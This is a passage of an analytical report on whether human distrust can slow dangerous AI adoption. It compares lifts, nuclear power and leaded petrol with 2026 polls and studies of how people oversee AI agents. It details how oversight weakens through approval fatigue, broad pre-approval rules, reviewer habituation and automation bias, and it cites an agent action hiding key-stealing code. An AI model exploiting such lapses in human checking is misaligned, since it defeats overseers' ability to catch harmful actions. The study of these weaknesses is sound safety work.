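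Even people in the trade misjudged how soon operatorless lifts would come. Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design* describes an Otis construction supervisor who in 1950 considered them impractical for busy offices. He proposed that operators run the lifts from the ground floor using closed-circuit television.

Driverless cars have so far followed a similar course, with engineering and safety causing most of the early delay. Google began its project in 2009, and its successor, Waymo, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By March 2026 Waymo served ten American cities, and TechCentral.ie's *Waymo robot taxis now running in 10 US cities* (2026) reported that it aimed to provide a million paid rides a week by the end of the year. It was then providing 500,000 a week, double the figure from less than a year earlier, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled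 Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. On 1 September it added Tampa, San Diego and Denver, bringing the total to 14, though CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026) notes that it covers only part of each city. In late October Waymo (2026) announced nearly 250 more square miles across five cities. In China, Baidu has run driverless taxis in Wuhan since 2022.

When Waymo does not operate somewhere, the law is often the reason. New Jersey, New York and Massachusetts still require someone in the driver's seat to keep the car safe, according to Vital City's *Where's Waymo?*, and Waymo's permits to test eight cars in New York City expired in March 2026. Elsewhere, passengers' fear does not seem to limit growth much, but ridership is a poor measure of distrust because people who distrust the cars can choose not to book one.

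Waymo reports that its cars had driven 270 million miles by September 2026, after 17 years of development. That is less than 0.01% of the more than three trillion miles Americans drive each year. Waymo estimates that its cars have prevented 841 crashes that would have injured someone. If so, the slow rollout has also left people injured in crashes that a faster one would have prevented.

### Nuclear power and nuclear weapons

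Public opposition had a much larger effect on nuclear power, although it began with wide public support. In 1953 President Eisenhower launched Atoms for Peace, a programme to promote civilian uses of nuclear energy abroad, and exhibitions toured Europe promising a prosperous atomic future. Power companies were often less keen than politicians and scientists, and many joined in only when governments took on the financial risk. By the 1970s nuclear power was controversial across Western Europe. *Pathways into and out of Nuclear Power in Western Europe* (Kirchhof, 2020) compares five countries.

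| Country | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | A narrow majority voted against nuclear power in a 1978 referendum | The country's only nuclear power station never opened |
| Sweden | In 1980 about 40% of voters chose the quickest phase-out on offer | The government kept its reactors and promised to close them in the distant future |
| Denmark | Parliament rejected nuclear power in 1985 | Denmark never built a nuclear power station |
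| Italy | Voters turned against it in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl accident | Italy closed its reactors |
| Germany | Politicians decided in 1998 to phase it out over about 20 years | The last reactors closed in 2023 |

The Austrian vote shows how strong this kind of barrier can be. Construction at Zwentendorf had begun in 1971 and cost several billion schillings, according to the House of Austrian History's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*, yet voters stopped the plant when it was ready to run. In West Germany, opponents also used the courts, and Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* describes how judges halted new projects until the government found a solution for nuclear waste. The government hoped to build a waste facility at Gorleben, but more than 50,000 people demonstrated against it in March 1979, just after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.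 The state's prime minister said he could not go ahead against such opposition.

Kirchhof's book covers only countries that at some point decided to give up nuclear power. It leaves out France and Britain, which kept nuclear power and have invested in new reactors. So distrust was enough to stop it in some democracies, but not in all.

Rival industries also contributed to distrust of nuclear power. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) finds that the growth of nuclear power fell immediately after Chernobyl and stayed lower, mainly in democracies. Fossil-fuel companies then gave more money to candidates for the US Congress, and politicians who received it were more likely to vote against nuclear power. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power, but no more likely to raise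 other public safety issues. These results are preliminary, and Chernobyl cannot explain the whole slowdown, because American utilities had stopped ordering reactors by the end of the 1970s. Fear of nuclear power lasted decades longer than fear of lifts, probably in part because a wealthy industry benefited from prolonging it.

The barrier had dangerous side effects. Utilities kept old reactors running past their planned retirement dates, and older reactors have more accidents. Countries also burned more fossil fuel. Makarin and colleagues estimate that people worldwide lost 318 million years of life to the resulting air pollution, though they advise readers not to take the figure literally.

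Nuclear weapons met none of these obstacles. The United States developed them in secret, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. A small group of British ministers decided to build a bomb in January 1947, and Parliament heard about it more than a year later. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, even though people objected to them no less than to nuclear power stations. Kirchhof notes that protesters in the 1950s objected mainly to military uses of nuclear energy, and turned against power stations in large numbers only later.

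A nuclear power station needs a site, a licence, lenders, customers and decades of political support, and its opponents can attack any of these, whereas a weapons programme needs a determined government with a large budget. Austrian voters could also keep nuclear power out of Austria by winning once, but opponents of nuclear weapons would have had to win in every country able to build them to keep the world free of them. Sweden gave up its plans for a bomb in the 1960s after a long public argument, but China still tested one in 1964.

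If an AI catastrophe needs only a few adopters, widespread public distrust would give little protection unless it changed the minds of those few. Barriers that act directly on potential adopters can still restrain them, as happened with nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but far fewer did. Plutonium and enriched uranium are hard to make, inspectors can look for them, and many governments accepted a treaty or relied on a powerful ally instead of building a bomb. Some of these barriers have no close equivalent in AI, since anyone who obtains the files of a trained model can copy them in minutes.

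Peaceful adoption of a technology can also make dangerous adoption easier. Atoms for Peace and similar programmes spread research reactors around the world. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

### Leaded petrol

Leaded petrol had to be widely used to do its harm, and its use spread easily. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a small amount of a lead compound stopped petrol engines from knocking. Drivers could buy the mixture from 1923. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous, and in October 1924 five workers died after exposure to the additive at a New Jersey refinery. Several cities and states banned leaded petrol, and the manufacturer suspended sales in May 1925 while an expert committee studied the danger for the US Surgeon General.

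The committee found no good grounds for a ban, though it called for more research, and sales resumed in 1926. It had examined men such as drivers and garage workers for only a few months, too short a time to detect a slow build-up of lead in the whole population. By the late 1930s about 90% of American petrol contained lead. The US government began to reduce the amount of lead in petrol in the 1970s and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

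Public acceptance gave no protection against leaded petrol because drivers could judge only its benefit, which they heard in a smoother-running engine. The lead went into the air and harmed children and passers-by over many years, and no parent could connect a child's learning difficulties with a particular tank of petrol. Industry also paid for most of the research over the next four decades. Distrust led to a pause after the workers' deaths, but most people had no reason to keep worrying once the committee had reported.

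Consumers did not end the use of leaded gasoline either. In the 1970s, American clean-air rules prompted carmakers to fit catalytic converters. Lead ruins these converters, so new cars needed unleaded fuel. Regulators then cut the lead in the remaining leaded gasoline, citing growing evidence that it harmed children. An AI system that satisfies each of its users while gradually weakening an institution could spread in much the same way, because good everyday experience would remove the distrust that might have slowed its adoption.

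### How much these cases can prove

Writers remember electrification and the lift because the delays were surprising, so these examples are not a random sample. Someone who wanted to show that technologies spread quickly could choose antibiotics and hybrid corn instead. A few famous cases can show that barriers can last for decades, but not how often they do.

The length of a delay also depends on when one starts counting. Operatorless lifts took about 60 years to reach busy offices if the count begins with the push-button lifts of the 1890s, and about 25 if it begins with the Otis system of 1925. If it begins with the machines of the early 1950s, which could handle office crowds, passengers' fear can explain only a few years of delay. Similarly, AI adoption will look slow if counted from the first neural networks and fast if counted from the first useful AI agents.

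Slow adoption of a benefit is also weak evidence that people will be slow to adopt something dangerous, because a technology can do harm quickly even if it raises productivity slowly. Factory owners waited 40 years for the full benefit of electricity because they had to rebuild their factories to get it. The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three weeks after the first nuclear test, without having to reorganise its economy around the bomb, train the public to use it or wait for prices to fall.

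Unlike most of these technologies, AI reaches people through phones and computers they already own. Electrification required power stations, cables and new buildings, and Waymo has to put a car on the road for every passenger it carries. Leaded petrol is the closest match in this respect, because it worked in existing cars and drivers bought it at pumps they already used.

Those who expect slow change can reply that easy access to a technology was never enough. AT&T was testing automatic switches in the 1900s and could make as many as it liked, but it still needed decades to adapt the rest of the company to them. Many factory owners bought electric motors and then attached them to the old shafts. A company that gives every employee a chatbot on the same day may likewise get faster emails but keep the same approvals, departments and meetings. This is a strong argument against expecting AI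 to transform the economy within a few years. Such delays also give some protection against catastrophes that require institutions to reorganise around AI.

The need to reorganise work gives much less protection if AI can fit into an organisation as it is. Feigenbaum and Gross note that firms can sometimes adapt a technology to their existing arrangements without changing the tasks around it. AT&T could not do this when it automated, because no machine could take an operator's place at the existing switchboard. An AI agent would fit in this way if it read the same emails, filled in the same forms and reported to the same manager as the clerk it replaced.

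## What surveys and usage records show about acceptance of AI

An office doesn't have to reorganise to use an AI agent that can take over a clerk's existing job, but someone there still has to agree to use it. Polls from 2026 show widespread unease about AI, while usage records from the same year show people giving it more work and more freedom. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because people can dislike where a technology is heading and still use it regularly.

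### What the public says

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China, although President Trump opposes a slowdown because he fears losing ground to China.

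It is less clear how this opinion would stop anyone from developing AI. In the same poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few people thought either main party had an advantage on it, so voters who want slower AI have no obvious party to support. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* describes a September poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not end it, and were hopeful about scientific advances but worried about jobs. Austrians who distrusted nuclear power in 1978 could vote against a particular power station, but there is no equivalent vote on AI development.

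King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports a Deltapoll survey of 2,055 UK adults, conducted in June 2026, in which 42% said they deliberately limited how much AI they used. Limiting AI use does not necessarily mean refusing it. Some of those limiting their use were positive about AI, and members of Generation Z, the youngest adults, were more likely than older generations both to use AI regularly and to limit their use. The 42% probably includes many people who use a chatbot for tasks such as planning a holiday but would never share a bank statement with it.

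Their most common reason, chosen by 29%, was concern about privacy, security and compliance. Another 22% preferred to keep working the way they do now, which is almost entirely habit. The most common reason may also be one of the easier ones to remove, because an AI company can address privacy worries with a stricter contract or by running the model on the customer's own computers.

British opinion of AI moved slowly between October 2023 and June 2026, while AI itself changed far more. The share of adults who see more risks than benefits rose from 48% to 52%, and the share who see more benefits fell from 38% to 34%. If each sample had about 2,000 people, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to three points, so the change is probably real but small.

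In the King's survey, 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to, which is the survey's strongest evidence against personal refusal as a safeguard. *Down with AI doom* (Devlin, 2026) quotes a respondent who saw "a vast difference between stopping using AI and stopping being exposed to AI". Kate Devlin, who co-wrote the King's report, still thinks people have power when they act together, and points to copyright lawsuits, protests against data centres, and tens of thousands of letters to members of parliament. Like nuclear power stations, data centres need sites and have neighbours who can object, but a company that loses one site can build elsewhere and serve the same customers from there.

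Many Britons also want the government to act. In April 2026 another polling company, Opinium, surveyed the public for King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026). Seven in ten were worried about AI's economic effects, and one in five expected it to cause civil unrest. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* adds that two thirds wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development. That is a better sign of a possible barrier than general worry, because respondents accepted a drawback. Slower development would mainly hurt the companies, however, and support might be lower if a law took away something people already used.

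### What researchers and AI companies' staff say

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most capable models. That majority could include both people who want longer tests before each release and people who want a worldwide ban. The figure may also be too high, because researchers who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it.

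An older survey found more optimism about AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 researchers to find out whether a public debate dominated by a few powerful voices reflected their opinions. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were roughly equal, and 9% saw more risks.

The two surveys used different questions, and the older one dates from the summer of 2024, before reasoning models existed, so together they don't show a collapse in confidence. A researcher can expect AI to do more good than harm and still want it to arrive slowly enough for people to deal with the harm.

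In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They wanted the ability to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown. They explained that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

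If a catastrophe began inside an AI company, the reluctance of people like the signatories would be one of the few adoption barriers in its way. Yet a month after the statement, Anthropic was running tens of thousands of agents on its own research and engineering. The signatories' worry may be sincere, but by their own account it gives little protection until their competitors agree to act on it too.

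### Users and working hours

The finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, is cited both by people who think AI is spreading at record speed and by people who think it has changed little. The first group quotes the 40%, which counts someone who used a chatbot once the same as someone who used it all day. The second group quotes the hours, which average between 12 and 84 minutes of a 40-hour week across all workers.

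Both figures are now out of date. ChatGPT alone had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by December 2026. The share of working hours spent using AI also seems to have grown, from a low level. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert predicted that AI would come to assist with 18% of American working hours, about four times the level at the time, which implies a 2025 level of 4% or 5%. That is somewhat above the top of the older range, although AI may assist with an hour of work without being used for the whole hour.

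Programmers are far ahead of this average. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which 31% of developers used AI agents in 2025 and 59% did in April 2026. The later survey was smaller, so the exact rise is uncertain. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, averaged 20 hours a week with it. On GitHub, the main website where programmers store and share code, the company found that the share of projects with signs of agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

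A national average can hide a large change in one occupation. Suppose 2% of a country's workers, all in the same occupation, use AI for half their working hours and nobody else uses it. AI use then takes up only 1% of the country's working hours, even though it has transformed that occupation. If those workers write the software for banks and hospitals, the 1% figure understates how much everyone else depends on AI.

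Hours also become a worse measure of AI use as people delegate more. In the imagined housing benefit office, the hours employees spent using AI would fall to zero just as the office came to rely on it completely. For most jobs in 2026, a low figure probably still means little use, but this will be harder to tell as agents take on longer tasks.

### How doctors use AI

Figures for doctors' use of AI depend heavily on the question asked. In the study that the AI Futures Project cites, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decision-making, which could mean anything from looking up a dose to choosing a treatment. In the American Medical Association's survey, 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, which is a specific and fairly serious use.

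The larger percentage does not necessarily mean greater reliance. Suppose all doctors see the same number of patients. If 76 of 100 doctors consult a chatbot, each for about one patient in 200, it plays some part in the care of 0.38% of the group's patients. If only 12 of 100 consult one, but each for about one patient in ten, the share is 1.2%, about three times as high.

The rise from 11% in 2023 to only 12% in 2024 is reasonable evidence that doctors were cautious, since they could easily have opened a chatbot in either year. But the figures reflect the models of that time, and doctors who found those unhelpful may judge later ones differently.

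The risk also depends on when a doctor consults a chatbot. The AI Futures Project's doctor does so only after making a treatment plan, so he still has his own plan if the answer is poor. A doctor who asks for a diagnosis before examining the patient may never form an independent view. A survey could record both as "use" despite their quite different risks.

### How much freedom users give AI agents

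People who use an AI agent decide whether to let it act, as well as whether to believe its answers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how much users of Claude Code let it do on its own. At the time, users had to approve each action by default, such as changing a file or running a command, but they could switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while those with 750 sessions used it over 40% of the time.

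The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they oversee the agent, letting it work and stepping in when something needs correcting, and are not necessarily giving up oversight.

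This is plausible, but more interruptions are not good evidence that users are taking more care about danger. When Anthropic sorted the reasons for interrupting, the largest group, 32%, was users supplying missing technical information or corrections. Another 17% stopped the agent because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and others had already received enough help. Once automatic approval is on, users no longer get requests they can refuse, so interrupting becomes their main way to object. Interruptions would therefore rise somewhat even if people watched no more closely than before.

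The comparison between new and experienced users has another weakness, which is that wary users may have given up early. If they did, the rate of automatic approval would rise with experience even if no individual became more trusting. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was an enthusiast who had averaged at least five a day. Anthropic also notes that some of the increase may come from people eventually changing a default they never liked.

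One result does support the idea that caution holds adoption back. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was steady and did not jump when Anthropic released a new model, which suggests that existing models could already do more than people let them. Anthropic calls this gap a deployment overhang. The gap is a barrier of sorts, but it was shrinking within months, a change that the length of the typical turn, about 45 seconds, does not show.

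Between August and December 2025, average interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Intervening less as an agent improves is sensible if its remaining mistakes are no worse than the old ones.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the likely cause as "approval fatigue", in which people click so often that they stop paying attention to what they approve.

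The 97% approval rate doesn't prove this by itself. Suppose one request in 100 is harmful. A careful user might refuse that one and two harmless ones, while a careless user might refuse three at random and almost always let the harmful one through. Both would approve 97%. Telling them apart requires knowing which requests were harmful, and that usually requires an experiment.

The company also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. These users are evidently willing to say no, which makes inattention a more likely explanation for their approving nearly every command. A plan comes at a natural pause and describes the work in ordinary language, and rejecting it saves time later, whereas a request to run a command interrupts work that already seems to be going well. Still, people may reject a plan simply because they would prefer a different design,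 so the 39% does not measure how many dangers they catch.

Many users stopped answering permission requests altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands in advance. Many of these rules were very broad. A rule that allows any Python program, for example, lets the agent do almost anything Python can do, including deleting files.

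In August Anthropic changed the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans, so that an automated check now reviews each action, blocks those it classes as risky and allows the rest. Usage records from after the change are harder to interpret, because a user who never changes the settings now grants the AI much more freedom than they would have in July. As with OpenAI's switch to automatic "thinking" in GPT-5, a developer changed how millions of people might use AI without having to persuade each of them.

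Firms can do the same for their staff. Garner Health, a customer named in Anthropic's announcement, made the automated check the default for all 550 employees through a central setting. A survey that counts firms would record it as one adopter, the same as a company where three people experiment with a chatbot. Anthropic naturally chose satisfied customers for its announcement, so these examples don't show how many firms have gone this far, but they do show that a whole company can adopt the check at once.

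### Evidence from outside the AI companies

Independent researchers have looked for a similar pattern in public records. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes that AI agents had proposed to projects on GitHub. The data contain 11,429 reviews from about seven months of 2025. A reviewer can approve a change, ask for corrections or just comment. Yu and colleagues compared the earliest tenth of each person's reviews with the latest tenth.

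| Measure | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for corrections | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Yu and colleagues split each reviewer's record into an earlier and a later half and found that 52% of reviewers had become more likely to approve agents' changes, 28% had become less likely, and 20% had stayed the same. In January 2025 reviewers approved agents' changes less often than people's changes in the same projects, but by June they approved agents' changes about ten percentage points more often, so they had not simply become more lenient about all code.

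Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this best, because reviewers who had merely learned to trust good code would have kept inspecting it as thoroughly and commenting as much. This argument is weak because reviewers often comment when they find something to fix, so better code would also attract fewer comments. Developers updated all the main agents in the data during 2025, and the study did not directly measure code quality. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the extra approvals could be rational if the code improved.

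*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) re-examined the same data and about 26,900 comments. Reviewers who were losing concentration might write vaguer or more repetitive comments, but the paper found no clear decline in the variety of their vocabulary, their technical detail, or the usefulness of their suggested corrections. This is slight evidence against habituation, although a reviewer can skim a long change and still write a precise comment about the one line they read.

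In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers, asking separately about the code their agents wrote and the actions their agents took. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. An agent can delete data or read a password while producing code that looks faultless, and reviewing the finished code would not reveal either action.

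Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved AI agents' actions without close review more often than developers who did not. Knowing about the danger evidently didn't make them careful. The heaviest users of agents may also be the most likely both to hear about accidents and to hurry through requests, in which case the knowledge itself might have no effect.

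Survey answers also link experience with AI to greater willingness to delegate. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) asked 448 developers at Microsoft how much autonomy they would give AI on particular tasks. Those with more experience of AI, or more tolerance for risk, accepted more. Years of writing software made no detectable difference, so professional confidence alone does not explain the pattern. Developers gave up less control over tasks they identified with personally, and wanted to keep work that depends on relationships, such as mentoring. This attachment may be a more durable barrier than distrust, since a more reliable agent would not remove it, but the tasks people are attached to are not necessarily the ones that are dangerous to delegate.

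Caution also varies with circumstances. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found, through interviews and a survey, that how closely people monitor an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, how much time they have and how tired they are. A tired engineer close to a deadline may approve an action that she would have refused that morning. Deadlines and emergencies can act as a common cause of such lapses by weakening the attention of everyone in an office on the same day.

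None of these studies follows people for years or covers a typical workforce. Even recruiting real people has become difficult. Wu and colleagues received 583 submissions and kept 203, after discarding hundreds completed implausibly fast and five in which the respondent identified itself as a bot or language model.

### Who appears in the records

The most detailed evidence about delegation comes from the companies that sell the agents. Only Anthropic can link one Claude Code session to another, and outsiders cannot inspect the conversations. Its 97% figure appeared in an announcement explaining why an automated check should replace human approval, so the company had a reason to stress how inattentive people are. The figure may still be right, and the independent studies are broadly consistent with it, but Anthropic alone chose which results to publish.

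The February study also examined 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on Claude. Of these, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic used Claude to make these judgements and could not always see what happened afterwards. A customer's staff might have reviewed an action later, or the whole exercise might have been a simulation.

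Even if the judgements are right, 0.8% of that sample is about 8,000 irreversible actions. Most were probably trivial, since sending an email to a customer counts as one, but the percentage doesn't measure how serious the worst ones were. Humans were also involved in 67% of actions in the most complex tasks, compared with 87% in the simplest, and mistakes in complex work are the hardest for a person to spot afterwards.

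Anthropic scored groups of similar actions by AI agents for risk and autonomy, each from 1 to 10. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, so those agents seemed to be following fairly close instructions. Hiding code that would steal access keys inside what looked like ordinary software scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. Anthropic believes many of these extreme cases were safety tests, but it warns that reassuring averages can hide the most dangerous uses. Almost half of all the actions were in software engineering, so the averages largely reflect how programmers use agents.

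Suppose 1,000 organisations each leave 1% of their dangerous decisions to an agent with nobody checking. In another group of 1,000, ten organisations leave all of these decisions to an agent with nobody checking, and the other 990 leave none. If every organisation makes the same number of dangerous decisions, the average is 1% in both groups. The two situations might be about equally bad for mistakes that hurt only an organisation's own customers. But if a mistake could start a war or release a pathogen, it matters a great deal that ten organisations have no human check, and making the other 990 more cautious would not help.

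The ten might not appear in any of these records. Anthropic sees only the use of its own models, and developers can't see how people use a model they have downloaded and run on their own computers. Malicious users have a strong reason to run models this way. Armed forces seldom publish how often officers overrule AI systems, and polls of the general public reach very few of the people who make such decisions.

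## Experiments on caution, habit and persuasion

Usage records can't show whether people approve more of their AI agents' actions because they have stopped checking or because the agents are better. Experimenters can find out by planting errors and counting how many of them people catch. Much of this research predates chatbots, and its best-known result is encouraging for those who rely on human distrust as a safeguard.

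### Distrust after an error

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to play university admissions officers and predict how well business students had done. A statistical model also predicted how well the same students had done. Some participants watched the model make 15 predictions and saw the true result after each one. Others made 15 predictions of their own, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether a bonus of up to $10 would depend on the model's next ten predictions or on their own.

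Using the model would have earned participants more on average, $1.78 against $1.38. Yet people who had watched it were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat them. The link between seeing both sets of predictions and rejecting the model was about 0.38 (0 means no link and 1 a perfect link). It was about 0.15 in the largest of the five experiments, in which 1,036 people ranked American states by their number of air passengers. In the admissions experiment, people who had seen no predictions rated their confidence in the model at 3.0 on a five-point scale, while those who had watched the model rated it at 2.5. People made larger mistakes than the model, but this did not reliably lower their confidence in themselves.

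A little control over the algorithm is enough to overcome this aversion. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) offered 288 people a model that predicted high-school students' maths results, and told them it was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose to use the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could overrule half the predictions. Those with the 10-percentile limit moved predictions by less than five percentiles on average. Further experiments found that people were as willing to use the model when they could change its predictions only slightly as when they could change them more, and that having some control kept them from losing confidence in it after it made a mistake.

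Relying on the model was sensible in these experiments, because it predicted better than the participants did. But an override button might make people equally comfortable with a system that has a rare and serious fault. An army may win over reluctant officers by requiring them to approve an AI system's decisions, whether or not they ever catch an error.

### Preferring the machine

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people preferred advice from algorithms to advice from other people. They had 202 people guess someone's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice (163 pounds), and let them guess again. People who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way towards it on average, and those who thought it came from other participants moved 30%. The same preference appeared when people predicted the chart positions of songs, and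 even when they predicted whether one person would find another attractive. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

The two sets of findings are compatible because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail and, before seeing any results, Dietvorst's participants also tended to favour the model or have no preference. People's choices also depend on whose judgement the algorithm would replace. When Logg and colleagues reran the air-passenger task without showing anyone past results, 88% of people chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, but only 66% chose it over their own.

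One of their experiments included 70 American national security professionals, who resemble the few powerful adopters more closely than students or online volunteers do. They gave little weight to advice from any source, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary people who had received the same algorithmic advice. This is evidence of reluctance among such people. But by ignoring the advice they lost at most a better chance of winning an iPad in a prize draw, and no rival was gaining an advantage by following it.

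Reviews of many experiments suggest that whether people prefer AI to a human depends on the task. Xin Qin and colleagues reviewed 163 studies and found, according to MIT Sloan, that people preferred AI when they thought it more capable than a human and the task did not depend on an individual's circumstances, as in forecasting a product's sales. Reluctance based on doubts about AI's capability should weaken as AI improves.

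Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. At that size, if one person rated a human service and another rated an AI service, the human service would get the higher rating about 56% of the time. Zehnle and colleagues also argue that this resistance is changing rapidly and often results from how researchers study it.

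People are also less willing to use generative AI after seeing it fail. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams and failing on one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively. Failures on easy diagrams did not reduce bids significantly more than failures on hard ones.

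If participants had expected the tool to do as well for them as it had in the demonstration, a chance to use it would have been worth 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five. Those who saw one failure therefore bid far below that value, while those who saw five bid only slightly below it. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, and doubts about doing that well may explain some of the gap. Still, much of their caution seems to have had little to do with the errors they saw.

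### People who stop checking

People pay less attention to repeated warnings, even when the danger is unchanged. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson and colleagues, 2015) reports brain scans of people who looked repeatedly at computer security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision fell sharply by the second viewing, but it fell less when the warnings' appearance changed. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of computer alerts about drug safety. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, so overriding them was often right. But a doctor who has correctly dismissed 19 alerts in a row may not read the twentieth, and Claude Code users may similarly stop reading permission requests.

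Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured it. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

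| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the cases that came with a misleading suggestion. The researchers had invented the suggestions, and a hospital would be unlikely to keep a product that was wrong so often. A more accurate product would mislead radiologists on fewer scans, but it would also give them less practice at disagreeing with it.

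Dietvorst's participants stopped trusting their model because they learned the right answer immediately after each prediction. But a radiologist may wait months to find out whether a scan showed cancer. Distrust is least likely to develop in jobs like radiology, where mistakes take a long time to discover.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. It also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) cites Dell'Acqua's finding that workers often put in less effort as their AI tools improved, a pattern known as "falling asleep at the wheel".

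People also reject good advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode an AI system's advice in 30.5% of trials, and more than two thirds of those overrides replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. That share is high partly because the advice was usually right, which gave participants more chances to reject good advice than bad. If the experiment's four groups were about the same size, its figures imply that the AI was wrong in a quarter of trials, and that participants overrode 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice, so they were only slightly able to tell the two apart. They made the correct choice about 64% of the time, and would have done so 75% of the time by accepting all the advice.

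Working doctors do not always copy what an AI system gives them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics, where a classifier could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. If the doctors had simply adopted the chatbot's assessments, their notes should have looked different. However, similar notes do not prove that the doctors would have caught a wrong assessment. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without one scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it evidently used it poorly.

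Over-reliance and under-reliance can therefore exist in the same profession. This weakens the case for relying on caution as a safeguard, because caution protects people only if they apply it to wrong advice.

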